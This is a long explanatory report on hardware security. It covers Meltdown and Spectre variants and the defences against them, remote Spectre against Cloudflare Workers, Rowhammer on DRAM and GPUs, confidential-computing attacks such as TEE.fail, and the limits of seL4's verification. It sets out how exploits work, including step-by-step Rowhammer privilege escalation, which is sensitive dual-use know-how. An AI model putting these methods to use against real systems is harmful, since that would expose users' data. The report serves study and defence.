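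Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at an average of 123 kilobytes per second by catching the exception each time. They reached 503 kilobytes per second with TSX, an Intel feature that can cancel a group of instructions without raising an exception. Only 0.02% to 0.03% of the bytes were wrong. They also recovered saved passwords from Firefox and, in a test set-up, read the memory of other customers' containers. Containers are separated environments that share one kernel, and cheap hosting companies often use them. None of these attacks relied on a bug in the operating system.

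Meltdown failed on AMD and ARM processors. Kocher and colleagues described the underlying flaw as specific to Intel. Lipp and colleagues were less sure, because a simpler test had shown that AMD and ARM chips also run instructions that follow an illegal memory access. They thought a faster version of the attack might succeed on those chips.

### Taking the kernel out of the page table

The main fix for Meltdown was kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). It keeps almost all of the kernel out of the page table used while an ordinary program runs, so Meltdown has no address to read from. KPTI predates Meltdown and, according to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), was originally meant to stop a side channel that revealed where the kernel was in memory.

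Lipp and colleagues confirmed that the patch stopped the leak. The design of Intel-type processors requires a few kernel locations to stay in the table. They contain no passwords or keys, but a pointer stored there could still reveal the kernel's position.

KPTI makes entering the kernel slower because the processor now has to switch page tables on the way in and again on the way out. The slowdown is greatest for programs that call the kernel constantly and slight for those that mostly compute. Other repairs would have reduced speed more or taken longer to introduce. Checking the permission before every fetch would have slowed every memory access. Lipp and colleagues thought switching off out-of-order execution would have been devastating for speed, but they expected a chip redesigned to distinguish kernel addresses from user addresses quickly to lose very little.

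KPTI closed one variant but does nothing against Spectre, where the victim reads memory it is allowed to read. Kernel data also passes through other parts of the chip, such as the store buffer, which holds writes on their way to the cache. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) recovered data from this buffer that the kernel had just written.

### Repairing Spectre

Programmers can block variant 1 by inserting an instruction that stops speculation after a risky check (usually lfence on Intel-type processors), or by forcing the index into range so that even a transient read stays inside the array. Either method protects that check against any variant 1 attack, but somebody has to find the check first. A compiler could protect every branch automatically, but this would make the program much slower. Protecting only the sensitive routines is not enough, because any other code in the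 same process can leak the same memory.

Variant 2 led to a much longer series of repairs, which Trujillo and Yan list in order in *TONTOU*. An early one, the retpoline, replaces each indirect jump with a return, the instruction that ends a function and goes back to where it was called. Processors predict returns from a separate list of recent calls, the return stack buffer. A retpoline makes a call just before the return, which puts a harmless location at the top of this list. The processor speculates to that location, regardless of what the attacker has planted in the branch target buffer. Because this prediction is always useless, the program has to wait for the real destination at every such jump. AMD at first recommended putting an lfence before each jump instead, but switched to retpolines after this proved insufficient.

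In 2022, the Retbleed attack showed that returns, which retpolines assume are safe, can also be exploited. On Intel chips, a long enough run of returns empties the return stack buffer, and the processor then falls back on predictions that an attacker can influence. On AMD chips, colliding entries in the branch target buffer could misdirect a return. Linux on Intel now counts calls and refills the return stack buffer before it runs out. The fix for AMD chips sent all kernel returns through a single return instruction and cleaned that instruction's predictor entry whenever execution entered the kernel.

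An attack called Inception defeated that repair. AMD processors sometimes predict a branch where the program has none, and Inception used such phantom calls to fill the return stack buffer with an address the attacker chose. AMD responded with saferet, which puts a safe entry on top of the buffer immediately before every return in the kernel. Like retpolines, saferet deliberately makes the processor mispredict every protected return.

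Newer chips also keep the predictions of user programs and the kernel apart in hardware, without the kernel having to turn this on each time. Intel calls its version eIBRS. A user program could still influence the kernel's predictions, because the predictor chooses among its entries partly by the history of recent branches, which the program could manipulate. Intel then recommended clearing that history on each entry to the kernel, with a software loop on older processors and a hardware setting on newer ones. A further attack, Training Solo, bypassed this defense by making the kernel's own branches train each other.

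In 2025, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi found in *Branch Privilege Injection* that the separation between user and kernel predictions can fail on Intel processors. The branch predictor receives its updates after a delay, during which the processor may switch from the user's program to the kernel. The hardware can then record a prediction under the wrong privilege level, which lets a user program train the kernel's branch predictions despite eIBRS.

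None of these repairs addressed variant 1 or Meltdown, and most blocked only the variant 2 route that somebody had just demonstrated. Broader options were available all along, but people avoided them because they slowed systems down. For instance, wiping all indirect predictions on every entry to the kernel would replace saferet, but with what Trujillo and Yan call a "hefty performance penalty".

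### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

Most of these defences clean or isolate the predictor some time before the processor uses it. In August 2026, Trujillo and Yan of MIT presented a class of attacks that exploit this gap. They named it TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use".

The technique relies on interrupts. An ordinary program can set a timer, and when it runs out, the processor stops its current work and runs a piece of kernel code called an interrupt handler. The handler contains branches that alter the predictor, though people had assumed it was harmless because it belongs to the kernel. If the timer runs out just after the predictor has been cleaned, the kernel then uses a predictor that the handler has altered.

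With saferet, the gap is two instructions long. Trujillo and Yan got interrupts to arrive in it by setting timers repeatedly and by pushing the two instructions out of the cache so that they took longer to run. With the system call they chose, about 2% of attempts put an interrupt in the gap while the registers contained values they controlled. They then used Inception to make the interrupt handler plant an address of their choice, which brought back an attack that saferet was supposed to stop.

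The complete attack ran on an AMD Zen 2 processor with an up-to-date Linux kernel and the default defences on. It took a median of nine minutes to locate the kernel, then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. Copying all 16 gigabytes of the test machine's memory at this speed would take about a century, whereas Meltdown at its fastest would need less than half a day. An attacker therefore has to look for specific data. Trujillo and Yan looked for the file that contains the hashed administrator password and found it in 5 of 10 attempts, which took 18 minutes on average.

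The evidence for Intel processors is thinner. Trujillo and Yan caused mispredictions in 0.037% of attempts on one Intel chip and 0.22% on another. They did this inside a kernel module they had written themselves, with an artificially long gap. They argue that real Linux code offers what a full attack would need, but they did not build one. On AMD's newer Zen 4, they saw no mispredictions with saferet in place.

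The manufacturers reacted differently. AMD released a patch, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Intel's short announcement, *TONTOU* (2026), says the company's existing guidance covers the attack and offers nothing new. It adds that Intel has not seen a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. Trujillo and Yan reply that the guidance never mentions interrupts and that Linux's default settings do not stop the technique. Arm said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that the behaviour would not give an attacker direct control over the predicted destination on its chips.

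One repair is to clean the predictor again at the end of each interrupt. This looks workable on AMD but could backfire on Intel, where the attack works only if the predictor's history is the same each time, and Intel's clearing loop would make it the same. A newer instruction that acts as a barrier for the history may solve this on recent chips. Blocking interrupts during the gap seems impractical for defences that clean the predictor only on entry to the kernel, because the computer would stop responding to timers, keyboards and networks whenever the kernel was running.

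### Cloudflare Workers: variant 1 in a shared process

The most general defense against variant 1 has been to keep secrets out of the attacker's process. Google's Chrome now runs different websites in different processes, so a script that can read all the memory in its process can get little data from other sites. This slows startup and increases switching between processes.

Cloudflare decided that it could not accept this overhead for Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on servers around the world. Workers runs code from thousands of customers in one process and relies on the language to keep them apart. To make Spectre impractical, Cloudflare removed the timers an attacker could use. The clock that a script reads does not advance while the script computes, and the script cannot start a second thread to measure time by counting.

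A script can still get the time from another computer. In 2021, researchers used this kind of remote clock to leak 120 bits per hour, though Cloudflare said they had reached that speed only in an ideal scenario. Cloudflare then introduced a monitor that checks the processor's performance counters and moves suspicious scripts into separate processes. It designed the monitor on the assumption that an attack would be too slow to steal much before being detected.

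Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, tested that assumption on Cloudflare's production servers. They stole a login token from another Worker, which they had set up themselves as the victim. Their attack leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy, which they report as 360 times the 2021 rate. At full speed, it takes a little over two minutes to leak a 200-character token, compared with about 13 hours for the older attack.

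The attack works like variant 1, except that the code checks whether an object has a certain type. After enough objects pass the check, the attacker supplies one of another type, and the processor transiently treats a number inside it as an address to read from.

Most of the extra speed came from a better way to amplify the signal. A cache hit and a cache miss differ by a few nanoseconds, while a remote clock is off by anything from microseconds to milliseconds. The 2021 attack repeated the whole leak 250,000 times for each bit. The new attack leaks the bit once, then reads memory in a pattern that keeps causing misses if a particular piece of data is in the cache and keeps causing hits if it is not. Repeating this pattern a few dozen times increased the median time difference to 1.17 milliseconds.

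The monitor missed the attack for two reasons. It moved a script only after the script had finished, and the attackers kept theirs running for hours by sending it messages over an open connection. It also counted mispredicted branches relative to a measure of how much code the script was running, and all the traffic with the remote clock inflated that measure.

Twelve bits per second is a best case, because Schwarzl and colleagues measured it at night on a lightly loaded server, with the clock on the same machine and both scripts pinned to it. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen report that the research took place in 2024 and early 2025, that fixes already protected customers when the results were published, and that Cloudflare found no sign of anyone using the attack.

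One of those fixes removes full-length memory addresses from many JavaScript objects. It stops this gadget, though others may remain. A broader fix, in use since September 2025, uses memory protection keys, a hardware feature that labels areas of memory and stops code without the matching key from accessing them. Only about 12 keys are available for thousands of customers. Assigning them at random would block roughly 92% of reads from one customer's memory to another's, so Cloudflare arranges memory so that customers whose memory is close together never share a key.

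Protection keys work whichever gadget the attacker finds, if the processor also enforces them on transient reads. Meltdown worked because Intel's chips enforced a similar permission too late. Cloudflare's servers use AMD processors, on which Lipp and colleagues could not get Meltdown to work.

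## How can an attacker change or read memory from below the software?

Spectre and Meltdown reveal data, but they can't alter it. A fault attack makes hardware compute or store a wrong value. Most fault attacks need equipment close to the target, but Rowhammer needs only permission to run an ordinary program.

### Reading one row until the next one changes

Main memory is made of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in a grid. To read one, the chip has to open its whole row, which empties the row into a buffer and then writes the charge back. Because charge leaks, the computer also refreshes every row, usually every 64 milliseconds. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it.

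Opening and closing a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, making some of their cells leak charge faster. Manufacturers had known about this kind of disturbance since the first commercial DRAM chip and tried to contain it with better insulation and factory testing. That became harder as cells shrank and moved closer together. If a program opens a row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

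Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed how widespread the problem was. Their program repeatedly read two addresses in turn and removed both from the cache. The addresses lay in different rows that shared a buffer, so the memory chip had to close one row and open the other for each read. This flipped thousands of bits in the memory of machines with three generations of Intel processor, and a few dozen in a machine with an AMD processor. A control program that read a single address left its row open and flipped no bits.

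They then tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers in a heated chamber, using their own memory controllers to open each row every 55 nanoseconds. Bits flipped in 110 modules, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Of three modules they examined closely, the most sensitive had a bit flip after as few as 139,000 openings, which takes about 8 milliseconds. A full refresh period allows 1.14 million openings.

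Since different rows hold different pages, a program can corrupt another program's data or the kernel's just by reading its own.

### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

Kim and colleagues expected that someone could turn these errors into an attack, and Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published one on Google's Project Zero blog. Their attack targets the page table, where each entry holds the number of the physical page that stores some of a program's data. If a bit in that number flips, the program's address leads to a different page. If that page holds one of the program's own page tables, the program can edit the table and give itself access to any page in memory.

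The exploit runs as an ordinary Linux program:

1. It hammers pairs of addresses in its own memory until it finds a cell that flips in a useful position. A flip in the lowest bit of a page number leads to another real page, while a flip in the highest bit leads past the end of memory and is useless. The same cells tend to flip every time, so the attacker can pick a good one in advance.
2. It returns the page containing that cell to the operating system, then maps one small file into its address space again and again. The kernel has to build a new page table for each mapping. Soon page tables fill most of memory, and one of them probably occupies the page with the weak cell.
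3. It hammers the same rows again. An entry in that page table changes and now points to a different physical page, which is likely to be another of the attacker's page tables.
4. It looks through its mappings for one that no longer shows the file. By writing there, it edits its own page table and gains access to all physical memory.

Seaborn and Dullien used this access to overwrite a program that always runs with administrator rights. They saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested but warned that the sample was too small to be representative.

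The processor correctly checked the page table at every access, but the table was wrong. A kernel proof can show that no sequence of kernel operations gives a program write access to its own page table, and a memory-safe language can ensure that no statement in a program writes outside its arrays. Both guarantees cover only writes, and this attack changed a memory location without writing to it.

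Seaborn and Dullien's second exploit also used Rowhammer, this time to change code that a checker had already approved. Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted programs, inspected every machine instruction before it ran. The exploit filled memory with approved instructions and hammered them until one turned into an instruction that the checker would have rejected. It could use 13% of the possible bit flips. Memory errors can defeat memory-safe languages in a similar way. In 2003, before Rowhammer was public, Govindavajhala and Appel showed how random memory errors could let a program escape from the Java virtual machine, the software that enforces Java's safety rules.

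### More refreshing and error correction

Computer makers first tried to fix the problem by refreshing memory twice as often. When Seaborn and Dullien updated one laptop's built-in software, the time to the first flip rose from under 5 minutes to almost 40. They suspected that the update had doubled the refresh rate. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the worst module had to be refreshed every 8.2 milliseconds, nearly eight times the normal rate, to remove every error. With the timings of their test equipment, refreshing would then take up about 16% of the memory's time instead of 2%.

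Servers usually have error-correcting memory (ECC). The common version adds check bits to each 64-bit word so that the computer can repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can go unnoticed. In one module, Kim and colleagues found about 9.7 million words with a single flipped bit, 181,856 with two, 2,248 with three and 18 with four. ECC stops most flips, but an attacker can look for the ones it misses. Later attacks got past ECC in DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5, three successive generations of memory.

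Kim and colleagues proposed a different repair called PARA. Whenever a row opens, the memory refreshes each neighbour with a small probability p. The chance that a neighbour gets no refresh during N openings is

(1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and N is 139,000, the chance of no refresh in time is about 10^-60. No pattern of accesses can improve the attacker's odds unless the attacker can predict the random choices. But if a cell flips after only 1,000 openings, the same p leaves a 37% chance of no refresh in time, so p has to rise as memory becomes more fragile.

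### Target row refresh and its blind spots

Memory manufacturers chose target row refresh (TRR), which is designed to detect which rows a program is hammering and refresh their neighbours early. A chip has far more rows than TRR has counters, so TRR can track only a few at once.

Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, tested 42 recent DDR4 modules. Most were specified to withstand an unlimited number of row openings, and none of the known Rowhammer patterns flipped a bit. The manufacturers had not published how their versions of TRR worked, but Frigo and colleagues wrote a program that could search for effective patterns without details of a chip's design. It tried patterns with many hammered rows, sometimes as many as 19, and flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules, including some from each of the three major manufacturers.

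They also switched TRR off and saw flips after 45,000 openings, about a third of the lowest number Kim and colleagues had found for DDR3. The memory had become more fragile, and TRR had hidden this. Blacksmith, a tool from 2022, hammers different rows at different rates. According to *GPUThor* (2026), it has flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte of DDR4.

TRR's designers also assumed that hammering a row endangers only the rows next to it. Kim and colleagues had seen some errors farther away. They suspected that these came from the way chips number their rows, but could not completely rule out that hammering affects more distant rows. Kogler, Juffinger and colleagues confirmed in *Half-Double* that it does. Google (2021) explained that if rows A, B and C lie side by side, an attacker can flip bits in C with a very large number of accesses to A and at most a few dozen to B. A defence that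 refreshes only A's neighbours protects B but not C. The full attack also used side channels and a Spectre attack, and took under 45 minutes on average on up-to-date Chromebooks with both ECC and TRR.

DDR5 has a better version of TRR, with fewer gaps spread over a much longer period. To exploit them, an attacker has to stay synchronized with thousands of refreshes, which earlier tools failed to do. Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Phoenix* with an attack that detects missed refreshes and adjusts its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested and gave them administrator rights on a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. All the modules came from SK Hynix, so the result doesn't show whether other manufacturers' DDR5 is also vulnerable. SecurityWeek reports that tripling the refresh rate stops Phoenix but reduces speed by 8.4%.

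These are all laboratory attacks, and in 2021 The Record knew of no case in which criminals or spies had used Rowhammer.

### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs), which also run most AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits there too, on an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attack could ruin the accuracy of another user's AI model by changing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It was unclear whether an attacker could do anything more precise.

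*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can apply Seaborn and Dullien's idea to a GPU, which keeps page tables in its own memory. NVIDIA's driver, the software that manages the GPU, places these tables in 2-megabyte blocks, and the first block lies far from any user's data. The attacker therefore has to fill that block and make the driver create another where he has already found a weak cell. Filling a block the obvious way would take about 256 gigabytes, far more than the GPU has, but forcing the driver to use smaller pages reduces this to one gigabyte. When the GPU is nearly full, creating a block pushes other data out to main memory, and the attacker can use the resulting delay as a timing side channel to detect each new block.

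In one attack, controlling a page table gave read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. The attack stole secret keys from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography and copied the weights of a language model. It also reduced the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one branch in another NVIDIA library.

Lin and colleagues then used the GPU to take over the rest of the computer. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can touch, was switched on. But the driver, which runs inside the kernel, shares some memory with the GPU and trusts what the GPU writes there. They wrote a false item count, which caused an ordinary buffer overflow in the driver and gave them administrator rights. The hardware fault had let them supply input that the driver's programmers had never treated as hostile.

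All this requires ECC to be off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default, because it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. They did not attack the high-bandwidth memory in most data-centre GPUs, and nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on it when they wrote. NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence, but in September 2026 *GPUThor* reported up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks and concluded that ECC does not make these GPUs secure.

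### Counting every row

In per-row activation counting (PRAC), as *Loaded Dice* (2026) describes it, the chip keeps a counter for each row and adds one every time the row opens. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip sends an alert, and the memory controller must pause normal work within 180 nanoseconds so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk.

PRAC is meant to guarantee that no row opens more than N times before its neighbours are refreshed, whatever the pattern of accesses. If every cell can withstand N openings of nearby rows, no bits flip. TRRespass, Blacksmith and Phoenix all depend on hammering rows that TRR fails to track, so a correct version of PRAC would stop all three, even if its designers didn't know about them.

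The guarantee still holds only if the limit is low enough for the chip's weakest cell and the refreshes reach every row that hammering can disturb. The standard partly addresses Half-Double by counting protective refreshes as openings too. The guarantee is harder to judge against newer effects. Lin and colleagues mention RowPress, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open longer, and ColumnDisturb, which spreads along the columns of the grid. A limit chosen for ordinary hammering could be too high for RowPress, which needs fewer openings.

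PRAC protects the contents of memory but does not guarantee how quickly programs can access them, and its protective commands give attackers a new way to slow that access. Each command stops all traffic on a memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. *JENGA* (2026) triggers these commands deliberately to delay other programs, which is a danger in systems that must respond by a deadline.

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added PRAC to the DDR5 standard in April 2024, according to *ARTA* (2026). Manufacturers do not have to include it. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says that current DDR5 systems lack PRAC but that upcoming versions of DDR5 and LPDDR6 will support it. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) measured an average slowdown of 8.4% from PRAC even without an attack. It also notes that existing DDR5 modules may stay in use for another decade.

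Seaborn and Dullien were already discussing proposals for arrays of counters in 2015. For most of the following decade, then, the obstacle was the cost of a known defence more than a failure to foresee the next attack. This favours the view that a fixed level of defence can be enough, at least against new ways of exploiting a known mechanism, though a different physical effect could still defeat the counters.

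### Confidential computing

So far the victim has trusted the owner of the machine. Confidential computing is meant to make that trust unnecessary. A customer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, and the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software cannot read. Before sending any secrets, the customer asks the processor for an attestation, a signed statement of what is running and on what kind of chip. The signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer.

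Confidential computing aims to shrink the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The customer still has to trust the processor, but not the cloud company's operating system or administrators. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX, which followed the earlier SGX.

*StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues found at CISPA, a German security research centre. Programs keep temporary data, including the place to resume after each function, in an area of memory called the stack. AMD processors speed up stack operations with a circuit called the stack engine. When two hardware threads share a core, a malicious host can use one to switch this engine rapidly on and off. The victim's stack pointer, which should mark the top of the stack, then holds the wrong address, so the victim reads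 the wrong value or resumes in the wrong place.

The attacker never sees the decrypted memory but can make the victim skip a password check or run different code. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated attacks on RSA keys, the login program OpenSSH, and sudo, which grants administrator rights on Linux. The flaw affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors when hardware threads share cores. AMD treated it as a vulnerability and issued patches for the processor's internal code, because SEV-SNP is supposed to resist a malicious host.

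### Tapping the memory bus

TEE.fail, published in 2025, describes an attack from outside the processor. The attacker plugs a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and records the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost under 1,000 dollars to build.

They did not have to break the cipher. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the leak to deterministic encryption. The ciphertext depends only on the key k, the address a and the data d:

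c = E(k, a, d).

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An attacker who can't decrypt the data can still tell whether a value has changed or returned to an earlier one.

This is enough to defeat constant-time code. The masking calculation from the section on timing hides which of x and y it chooses, but it still stores the chosen value. If an attacker has seen the ciphertext of x at that address before, he can recognise it and learn the bit that selected it. The definition of constant-time code leaves out stored values on the assumption that nobody can observe them.

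According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), TEE.fail extracted the complete provisioning certification key, on which the processor's attestations depend, from Intel TDX. On AMD SEV-SNP, it got around a feature meant to hide ciphertext from attackers. Battering RAM, a related attack from the same year as TEE.fail, uses an interposer to make two addresses point to the same memory location.

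Fixing this requires changing the encryption circuit inside the processor. Intel's SGX for consumer processors varied the encryption at every write, which defeats this kind of comparison, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust new hardware as unrealistic as of 2026.

### Does "out of scope" answer the customer?

AMD and Intel replied that their products' security models do not cover physical attacks of this kind, which accurately describes what the products guarantee.

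Saying that physical attacks are out of scope is a poor answer to a customer who bought protection from the machine's owner. Theobald says AMD's encryption is meant to protect a customer's data even if the cloud provider tries to get at it. The provider owns the building and employs the people who install the memory, and Theobald's description doesn't rule out physical attacks. Some specialists have also understood the promise broadly. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) uses a security model it calls standard for the field, in which attackers may eavesdrop on the memory bus and tamper with the data.

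Encryption still protects against a thief who removes a memory module and reads it once, since TEE.fail depends on watching the same address over time. But a customer could hardly guess that the manufacturers' promise covers only a single reading of the memory.

A large cloud company guards its data centres, so few people could install an interposer there. Customers who know that their virtual machine runs in such a data centre can reasonably rely on this, but an attestation shows only that a genuine chip signed it, not where the chip is. An attacker can buy such a chip, extract its key at home and sign false attestations with it. A customer who accepts any genuine chip may then send secrets to an unprotected machine elsewhere.

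Software alone can sometimes steal attestation secrets as well, so ruling out physical attackers does not always protect them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that runs the attacker's code on the chip's built-in security processor, then reads the seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, as well as the chip manufacturer, should vouch for the machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to provide assurance that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. Either approach would make a key that an attacker extracts at home less useful, but customers would again have to trust whoever controls the building.

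## What did the seL4 proofs cover, and can proofs be extended to timing and speculation?

The attacks in the last three sections exploited behavior that the models behind software proofs leave out. The seL4 operating-system kernel, developed in Australia, is a good example of exactly where such a model ends, because its developers publish a list of what their proofs assume. They have also spent years trying to extend the proofs to cover timing.

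seL4 is a microkernel. It keeps only the functions that need kernel privilege, such as managing page tables and passing messages, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Böhme puts it at 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

### From the specification to the machine code

seL4's developers wrote a specification of what the kernel should do and proved in 2009 that the C code does only what the specification allows. This property, functional correctness, rules out buffer overflows and many other bugs, because the specification never allows the kernel to write past the end of a block of memory. On some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

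The developers also proved that the specification satisfies integrity and confidentiality. The C code inherits both, but confidentiality took extra work. If the specification allows two results, the C code could produce one or the other depending on a secret and still be correct. Toby Murray and colleagues published the confidentiality proof in 2013, using a version of the specification that doesn't leave such choices open. They proved a form of noninterference between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart and runs in turn.

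The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, small defects turned up in every unverified area, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the developers' own account, but it is what one would expect if the proof works.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply. The main ones are:

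- The handwritten assembly code (about 340 lines on ARM) and some 1,200 lines of boot code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the caches and the store of recent page-table entries correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are absent or well behaved.
- The developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. The proof checker doesn't force them to be complete here.
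- For confidentiality only, the model contains every channel through which information can flow.

Rowhammer violates the second assumption, which would undermine both the integrity and confidentiality proofs. The last assumption is unusual because the developers acknowledge that it is false. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which are storage channels inside the kernel and not timing channels. In a storage channel, information passes through stored values such as the contents of memory.

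### Did Spectre violate the proof?

Böhme uses seL4 as an example of a guarantee that failed. He writes that Spectre "was shown to violate the confidentiality guarantee" and that seL4 must therefore also satisfy the constant-time property. But the seL4 project says its proof "excludes timing channels which must be dealt with empirically", so the project never claimed to have ruled out attacks that use them.

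The seL4 project is right that Spectre does not contradict its proof, because Spectre extracts data by timing the cache and the proof's model has no clock. Böhme refers to Spectre in general and does not cite an attack on seL4. He lists the case under "unknown unknowns", which doesn't fit well, because seL4's developers were publishing measurements of its timing channels years before Spectre.

Böhme is right about what users get, because on an affected processor one program can still learn another's data even if the proof about storage channels is correct. CSIRO's *Crisis*, a blog post from the Australian research agency that then housed the seL4 team, also described Spectre and Meltdown as breaking confidentiality. Readers could also easily miss the exception for timing. In its summary of the proofs, the project promises that the kernel prevents programs from learning each other's information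 without authorisation, and the exception is on another page.

His remedy of making all the kernel's code constant-time would not be enough, because one program could still leave a pattern in the cache that another could detect by timing, without the kernel handling a secret. Böhme also argues that seL4 could recover its guarantee only by formalising a separate rule for every optimisation that might leak, including future ones. The seL4 team has been looking for a method that doesn't need a separate rule for each one.

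### Measuring the timing channels

In 2014, David Cock and colleagues published about 2,000 hours of measurements of two timing channels on seL4. One ran between two programs that shared a cache, and the other was a remote attack on encryption in OpenSSL. They tried three defences on several generations of processor. The first gave each program its own part of the cache. The second switched programs after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, which made the clock less useful to an attacker. The third delayed a server's replies until a set time.

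These defences were highly effective on older processors but weaker on newer ones, which are less precise about when they report events such as reaching an instruction count. This imprecision created new channels, so a defence that had passed careful tests on one chip could fail on its successor.

### Partition, flush and pad

Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues then developed time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms to close timing channels between domains. They assumed the worst case, in which a malicious program (the Trojan) knows a secret and deliberately signals it to a spy in another domain. A defence that stops this covert channel also stops accidental leaks through the same hardware. Sison writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that every piece of microarchitectural state must either belong to one domain or be reset before the next domain runs. In practice this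 takes three steps.

1. **Partition.** In the large outer caches, the physical address of a piece of data determines where it can go. The kernel gives each domain only pages that go to that domain's part of the cache, a technique called cache colouring.
2. **Flush.** Programs cannot divide the small caches and predictors inside the processor core in this way, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches domains. It also flushes the parts of the outer cache that hold its own shared data.
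3. **Pad.** A flush can take longer if the Trojan has changed a lot of data, and the spy could notice the delay. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time before it lets the next domain run.

Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, show how to calculate that time. If the timer that ends a domain's turn is due at T0, the next domain starts at

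T0 + w0 + w1 + w2 + w3.

Here w0 is the longest possible delay from handling another interrupt, w1 is the longest time needed to flush the shared part of the outer cache, w2 is the longest time needed to flush the state inside the core, and w3 is the longest time for the switch itself. If these add up to 40 microseconds and the Trojan can make the real work take anywhere between 10 and 35, the spy still starts after 40 microseconds every time. The kernel also blocks interrupts from devices that belong to other domains, because the Trojan could otherwise make one of those devices interrupt the spy at a chosen moment.

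This method doesn't depend on knowing how an attack works. If the flush resets a component, the Trojan cannot use that component to signal across the switch, even if nobody has thought of that attack yet. The GateBleed paper's preferred remedy for Intel's matrix unit follows the same principle.

### What x86 and Arm lacked

Ge found that time protection worked as far as the hardware supported it, but that current hardware did not support it fully. As Sison reports, the x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no instructions to flush many components inside the core. Software couldn't switch some of these components off, so some channels could not be closed. On x86, flushing the small first-level cache required flushing every other cache too, which is very slow. None of the processors had a hardware mechanism for waiting until an exact time, although waiting in software worked well in Ge's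 measurements.

The seL4 researchers at UNSW Sydney worked with ETH Zürich on a processor that supplies what was missing. They used Cheshire, an open platform based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement. A new instruction, fence.t, flushes all the state inside the core and then waits until a preset time. The kernel can also divide Cheshire's outer cache into partitions of different sizes and flush them separately. Cache colouring, by contrast, allows only equal parts in fixed positions, which wastes memory.

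Sison says these features made a proof feasible. Where older chips had no suitable flush, Ge sometimes overwrote a cache by loading known data into it. Proving that this removes every trace of the Trojan would require an exact model of how each cache decides what to evict. A manufacturer is more likely to promise a working flush instruction than to publish how its caches evict data and commit to never changing it.

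### How far the proof has come

Sison and colleagues wrote the first machine-checked proof of this kind in Isabelle, the proof assistant that the seL4 team uses. Their property concerns any two machine states that look the same to an observer. If the schedule is the same in both, and the running domain has the same information to send the observer through permitted channels, then the states that result from the next step the observer can notice must also look the same to it. When the observer is running, what it can observe includes the clock and any part of the cache that affects its speed.

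The theorem holds for every observer, and its proof is about 7,900 lines long. The theorem applies to a general model of an operating system, so seL4's developers still have to show that their kernel fits the model. As of 2026, Sison described adding time protection to seL4's existing proofs as ongoing work.

The model runs one domain at a time, so it doesn't cover an attacker who runs on another core while the victim is running. It also assumes that a program, or the kernel acting for it, touches only memory that the running domain may access. Transient execution can violate that assumption. In Meltdown, an attacking program reads kernel memory and then times its own cache accesses, all in one turn, before any flush. Time protection also doesn't help when the attacker and the victim share a domain, as they would if one process held the code of many Cloudflare customers.

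### A contract for what a processor may leak

These cases need a more detailed description of what a processor reveals while a program runs. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) explains how to write one as a list of rules. Each rule pairs a condition with the information that leaks whenever the next instruction meets that condition.

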